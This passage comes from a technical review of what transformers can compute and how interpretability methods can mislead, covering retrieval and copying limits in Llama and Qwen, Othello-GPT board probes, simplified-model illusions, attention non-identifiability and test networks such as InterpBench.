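The LLMs succeeded reliably only at checking whether all bits are 1 and at finding a link in a graph, which both require looking for a single item. They solved some short majority and retrieval problems but failed on longer inputs. Small transformers learned majority and simple retrieval at all sizes, but could not find the link when trained only on the final answer.

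This does not contradict the expressivity theorems, because an LLM that fails at majority may still have an architecture that could solve it with other weights. The small networks were also trained on thousands of examples of a single task, whereas the LLMs saw three examples in a prompt. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenization, training data and the effects of learning many tasks at once as possible explanations, but their experiments do not separate these. The architectures of the closed models are also not public, so outsiders can only assume that they match the transformers in the theorems.

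### Right and left

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effects of architecture from those of pretraining. It used extended C-RASP to make predictions for retrieval and copying tasks. In retrieval, the model sees a string and a query token, and must return the token immediately to the left or right of where the query appeared in the string. If the query appears several times, the instructions specify the first or last occurrence. In copying, the model repeats the string forwards or backwards.

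The theory guarantees length generalization for some of these tasks, and direction never makes a difference. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion) on the tasks, with strings of 10 to 50 characters. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of up to 100 characters and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 characters.

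| Task | Guarantee | Llama and Qwen, prompted | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, query occurs once | yes | fairly good to the right, worse to the left | perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | yes | poor, and worse to the left | perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | no | poor, and worse to the left | less accurate |
| Copy without repeated characters | yes | good forwards, worse backwards | perfect |
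| Copy with repeated characters | no | nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | less accurate |

Llama and Qwen did better to the right than to the left with every prompt and at every length. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" did not cause it. The gap also appeared in a more practical task, listing the entries of a software project's change log. Llama listed them almost perfectly in the given order but did worse in reverse. Qwen could hardly do this task at all.

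Fine-tuning largely removed the gap between left and right in GPT-2 XL. The gap therefore seems to come from pretraining, as the theory implies, since the architecture can learn both directions equally well. Veitsman and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama or Qwen, so this is untested in those models.

Attention heads may explain the gap. Besides induction heads, which copy the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, the researchers found "anti-induction" heads, which copy the token before it. Disabling induction heads damaged forward copying, and disabling anti-induction heads damaged backward copying, in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads the task needed. Induction is presumably more useful for learning to predict the next word, but nobody has traced the difference to particular training data.

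GPT-2 XL's failure to find the last occurrence in longer strings is also relevant to the dispute about one-hop induction, because the two tasks are nearly the same. In the longer strings, all occurrences of the query were in the first half, so the model could not find them by looking back only a short distance. The result on this stricter test agreed with the C-RASP prediction.

It is less certain that the theory applies beyond absolute encodings. Veitsman and colleagues also trained small transformers with rotary encodings, and most results matched the predictions. But networks trained directly to copy strings without repeats did not generalize perfectly, although the theory predicts perfect generalization for absolute encodings. The researchers obtained perfect copies only by running a network trained on retrieval once for each character.

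### Copying long passages

Llama and Qwen were nearly perfect at forward copying of repeated characters, a task on which the theory doesn't guarantee success. To see whether the limit appears in longer texts, Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy paragraphs of shuffled pseudo-Latin, each about 500 tokens long. With the same prompts, the models had copied passages of similar length from recent research papers without a mistake.

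The researchers called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places, as with "old" in "old dog, old cat". An induction head that matches only the current token does not have enough information to select the right continuation. In nearly correct copies, the error almost always began at an ambiguous token. In one case, the model jumped to an earlier continuation of the same word and inserted a stretch of text that did not belong.

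Each paragraph contained about 32 different ambiguous tokens and 40 to 42 unambiguous ones. Each ambiguous token must occur at least twice, so together they probably fill more than half the positions, and some clustering of errors there would arise by chance. But chance alone would still leave many errors at unambiguous tokens, and the researchers found hardly any.

The limit on copying therefore also holds in LLMs, but in a different form. Small transformers copy long strings inaccurately, whereas Llama and Qwen make occasional errors when copying repetitive text with little meaning. Pretraining made forward copying much more reliable than the theory suggests. It did not bring a similar improvement in finding the first occurrence of a token, even though transformers can learn this task according to the theory.

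### Writing out the steps

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate results gets another pass with each new token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. To compute parity, it could go through the string and write after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which takes only one simple step per bit. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that, with enough such steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation.

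When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at medium effort, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and retrieving three bits to check whether all were 1. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's answers ran out of space, depending on the format, but excluding them would not have changed any grade. The bracket failures may come from the unusual answer format, which required listing every permitted next token after each bracket.

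## When does the difference lie in the analysis rather than in the network?

Two researchers can examine the same weights and reach different conclusions. This happened with a published Clock network, whose first layer turned out to contain the Pizza's disc. It also happened with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, when a second team changed the labels its probes had to predict.

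### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of squares, such as C5, without the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

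The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, while small nonlinear networks got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels. It labeled the discs of the player about to move "mine" and the opponent's discs "yours". With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

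A two-move example shows why the labels matter. Suppose Black opens on C5 and White replies on E6. The disc on C5 stays black throughout, and the disc on E4 stays white. Let the network store s = +1 for "mine" and s = −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

| | t | s for C5 (black) | s for E4 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| After move 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

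To tell "mine" from "yours", a probe needs only the sign of s. The colour is the product s · t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, as + bt + c. Its average over the two black entries is c, and so is its average over the two white ones, so no choice of weights gives both black entries a higher score than both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product. (A real probe reads one square at a time, but all four cases occur on the same square in different games.)

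The new labels also suit the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own. Its linear probes worked even on a one-layer Othello network. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

Both teams also changed the activations to test whether the network used its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. The nonlinear code was therefore an artifact of the labels, but the results still support the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board.

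### What a probe score should be compared with

A linear probe for black and white still gets about 75% of squares right, but this is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a classifier that did not use the network. Its input was a summary of the moves, which included who had placed a disc on each square and when, but not which discs later changed colour. It got 80% of squares right.

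Garg calls the classifier's score the floor and rescales a probe's score as

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling for Othello is 1 because the moves determine the board exactly. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986 against a floor of about 0.81, so U is just over 0.9.

Garg applied the same test to published probes of Llama 2, an older family of open language models. The baseline score here came from a classifier that saw only the spelling or wording of the text.

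| What the probe predicts | Measure | Text alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | accuracy | 49% | 97% |
| Age group of the user in a conversation | accuracy | 98% | 98% |

The world map and the transfer from numbers to translations hold up well. The New York result does not, because names of places there often contain a borough or a street number. The conversations about age came from role-play written to reveal the user's age, so a high score doesn't show whether the model formed its own representation of it. A floor also depends on the classifier's inputs, and a better classifier might raise it.

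These are tests of the baseline, and none changed the labels as Nanda and colleagues did. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used larger architectures, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, but retrained them on Othello moves. It matched their internal representations to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. This extends the Othello result to larger networks but gives little evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

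### One board or many local rules

A probe can show that the activations encode the board state without showing how the network computes it. Othello-GPT cannot update the board move by move, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found many narrow rules. One of them marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. They also counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal. For about 75% of these, they found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects a small group of such arrangements almost perfectly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search for such neurons.

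Lin and colleagues called their work an interim report and could not rule out that the network also used a compact algorithm alongside the rules. A reader commented on the post that an ordinary program that checks for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs, and that its algorithm would be hard to recognize if all the checks ran in parallel. The same problem arises in the dispute about whether LLMs add numbers with a bag of heuristics.

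Some evidence suggests that the network has more structure than a collection of unrelated rules. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the probe directions for different squares share a common structure that separates the square from the disc's owner. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the board representation.

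Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned pretrained networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should make the same prediction for two games that lead to the same position, and often different predictions for different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84.

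The pretrained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got squares wrong without changing the set of legal moves. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a network can represent nearly all of the board and still learn new tasks from something simpler. The researchers also trained their own networks, whose top move was legal about 90% of the time by one reported figure, so these networks may have represented the board less accurately than the original Othello-GPT.

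How well Othello-GPT appears to follow the rules depends on how errors are measured. Li and colleagues counted only the top move and found almost no errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability of all illegal moves, which rose during the game to 7.1% at move 58. They also built a detector for illegal moves from the distance between successive activations. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Applying it to SAE latents raised this to about 75% with the best of eight SAE types, but only some types helped.

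### Simplified copies that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ) { }, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. The networks had to choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least 10 positions back. The test data differed from the training data in one of three ways:

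- **Seen structures:** the order of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with other bracket types. The networks were perfect.
- **Unseen structures:** the order itself was new. The networks were nearly perfect.
- **Unseen depth:** the nesting went deeper than in training. The networks were right about 75% of the time.

One attention head in the second layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues projected its 32-dimensional keys and queries onto the main directions found in 1,000 training strings. A copy of the network that kept only four of these directions made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of strings with structures seen in training. It often disagreed on unseen structures, where the original made almost no mistakes. Replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones had much the same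 effect.

The strongest directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and the copies often chose a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. Directions that hardly vary in the training data can be the ones that separate deeper levels. The copy with eight directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues simplified a copy of the network by forcing the head to put all its attention on its highest-scoring bracket, the copy did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. The original often gave the right bracket the highest score but put too much attention on others.

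The second experiment used four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java functions with up to three levels of brackets, then tested on more deeply nested Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Copies with simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on the new languages than on Java, but deeper nesting made no clear difference. The gap was largest for names that had occurred earlier in the same function. Reducing one head from 64 to 16 directions lowered agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head behaved like an induction head, so a researcher relying on its simplified version would have underestimated how well copying generalizes.

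In modular addition, a researcher can avoid this problem by checking a simplified copy on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Nobody can test every input to an LLM, and a copy that explains nearly all the variance on familiar text may still be wrong about unfamiliar text. Similarly, an SAE's accurate reconstructions do not show that it found the right features. Friedman and colleagues tested only small transformers and simplified one component at a time, so their experiments do not establish how large the gaps are in LLMs.

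### Many attention patterns, one task

The attention pattern of the head in Friedman and colleagues' bracket networks was easy to read because it pointed to the bracket that needed closing. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer can solve the same kind of task with very different attention patterns.

Their proof concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer adds up contributions from all earlier brackets and rescales the sum to a fixed length. Let v be the sum for some string, and let u be the combined contribution of one matched pair, such as. Inserting β such pairs into the string changes the rescaled sum to

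(v + βu) / ‖v + βu‖

The inserted pairs do not affect which bracket has to close next. But if u is not zero, the rescaled sum approaches u/‖u‖ as the number of inserted pairs, β, grows, and the information in v is lost. For example, let v be (1, 0) if the open bracket is round and (0, 1) if it is square, and let u be (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 inserted pairs, the two rescaled sums are about (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711), which are almost impossible to tell apart. A network that is right at every length must therefore have u = 0, so that the two brackets of a pair cancel.

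Wen and colleagues' balance condition limits how the attention to an opening bracket relates to the attention to its partner, but leaves the rest of the pattern largely free. Even uniform attention can satisfy it. In the string ( [ ] {, the contributions of [ and ] cancel, which leaves ( at depth 1 and { at depth 2. The MLP can then find the deepest remaining bracket and predict }. Someone who looked only at the uniform attention would see no sign that the network was matching brackets.

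Networks trained on the same task can learn very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small networks on strings with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. They compared the attention patterns from 40 seeds on one string by adding up the squared differences between them. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. When they supplied the first layer's output themselves, as a one-hot vector for each combination of type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The choice of encoding can make a pattern look like the natural solution when it is one of many.

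Most of these patterns did not point to the last open bracket, unlike those in Friedman and colleagues' networks. Those networks had 20 bracket types instead of two, deeper nesting and a different way of encoding positions, and any of these could explain the difference.

Regularization does not necessarily make the pattern readable. Wen and colleagues proved that, with sufficiently weak weight decay, the best solutions still come close to meeting the balance condition, but many different patterns do so. They also tried a task-specific penalty, applied whenever adding matched brackets in front of a string changed the network's predictions. It brought the networks closer to balance and improved their accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, but it did not favour the pattern that people find easiest to interpret.

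The paper extends the warning to single weight matrices. Removing weights from a large random transformer can produce two networks that share a given matrix but compute different functions. Neither result rules out analysing several components together or testing them by intervention.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can judge a method of analysis directly by testing it on a network whose mechanism they already know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to create such networks. One is to compile a program into weights. The tool Tracr does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The other is to train a network while forcing it to follow a chosen mechanism.

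If researchers already know a network's circuit, they can count the mistakes made by a method for finding it. Suppose the circuit has 10 connections and the method reports 12, of which 9 are correct. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. In an ordinary network, researchers can only check how well the reported circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. That is why *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a small transformer trained to use a circuit chosen in advance to complete sentences with the right name.

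Compiled weights can make a method look better than it is. If a compiled network keeps each variable in its own dimensions and sets every weight outside the program to zero, a method that reports all components with nonzero weights would find the circuit without error. In a normally trained network, nearly every component has some effect, so the same method would report almost all of them. Features in a trained network may also overlap, and a method that cannot handle superposition would then fail there despite working on the compiled network.

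InterpBench, a collection of test networks, is meant to reduce this problem by training new transformers to follow Tracr's circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains that the training aligns each component with a step of the compiled program and penalizes contributions from components outside the circuit. The usual form of this training requires that swapping a component's activations between two inputs change the output as swapping the corresponding step's values would in the program. The resulting weights and activations are closer to those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

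However, the penalty discourages the backup components that take over in language models after an ablation, so a method that such backups would mislead may still do well on InterpBench. The circuits are also very small. The 2026 study added explanations to 84 of them to test whether AI agents can work out what each part does. Those 84 circuits contain only 163 annotated components, about two each.

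Training can also fail to reproduce the program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to the collection. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers did not match their program on new inputs, leaving eight. Leaving out the failures is necessary, because otherwise the supposed answer would be wrong, but it may favour programs that are easy to learn. A method that fails on the remaining networks has a clear defect, but one that succeeds still needs testing on circuits with more parts, overlapping features and backups.
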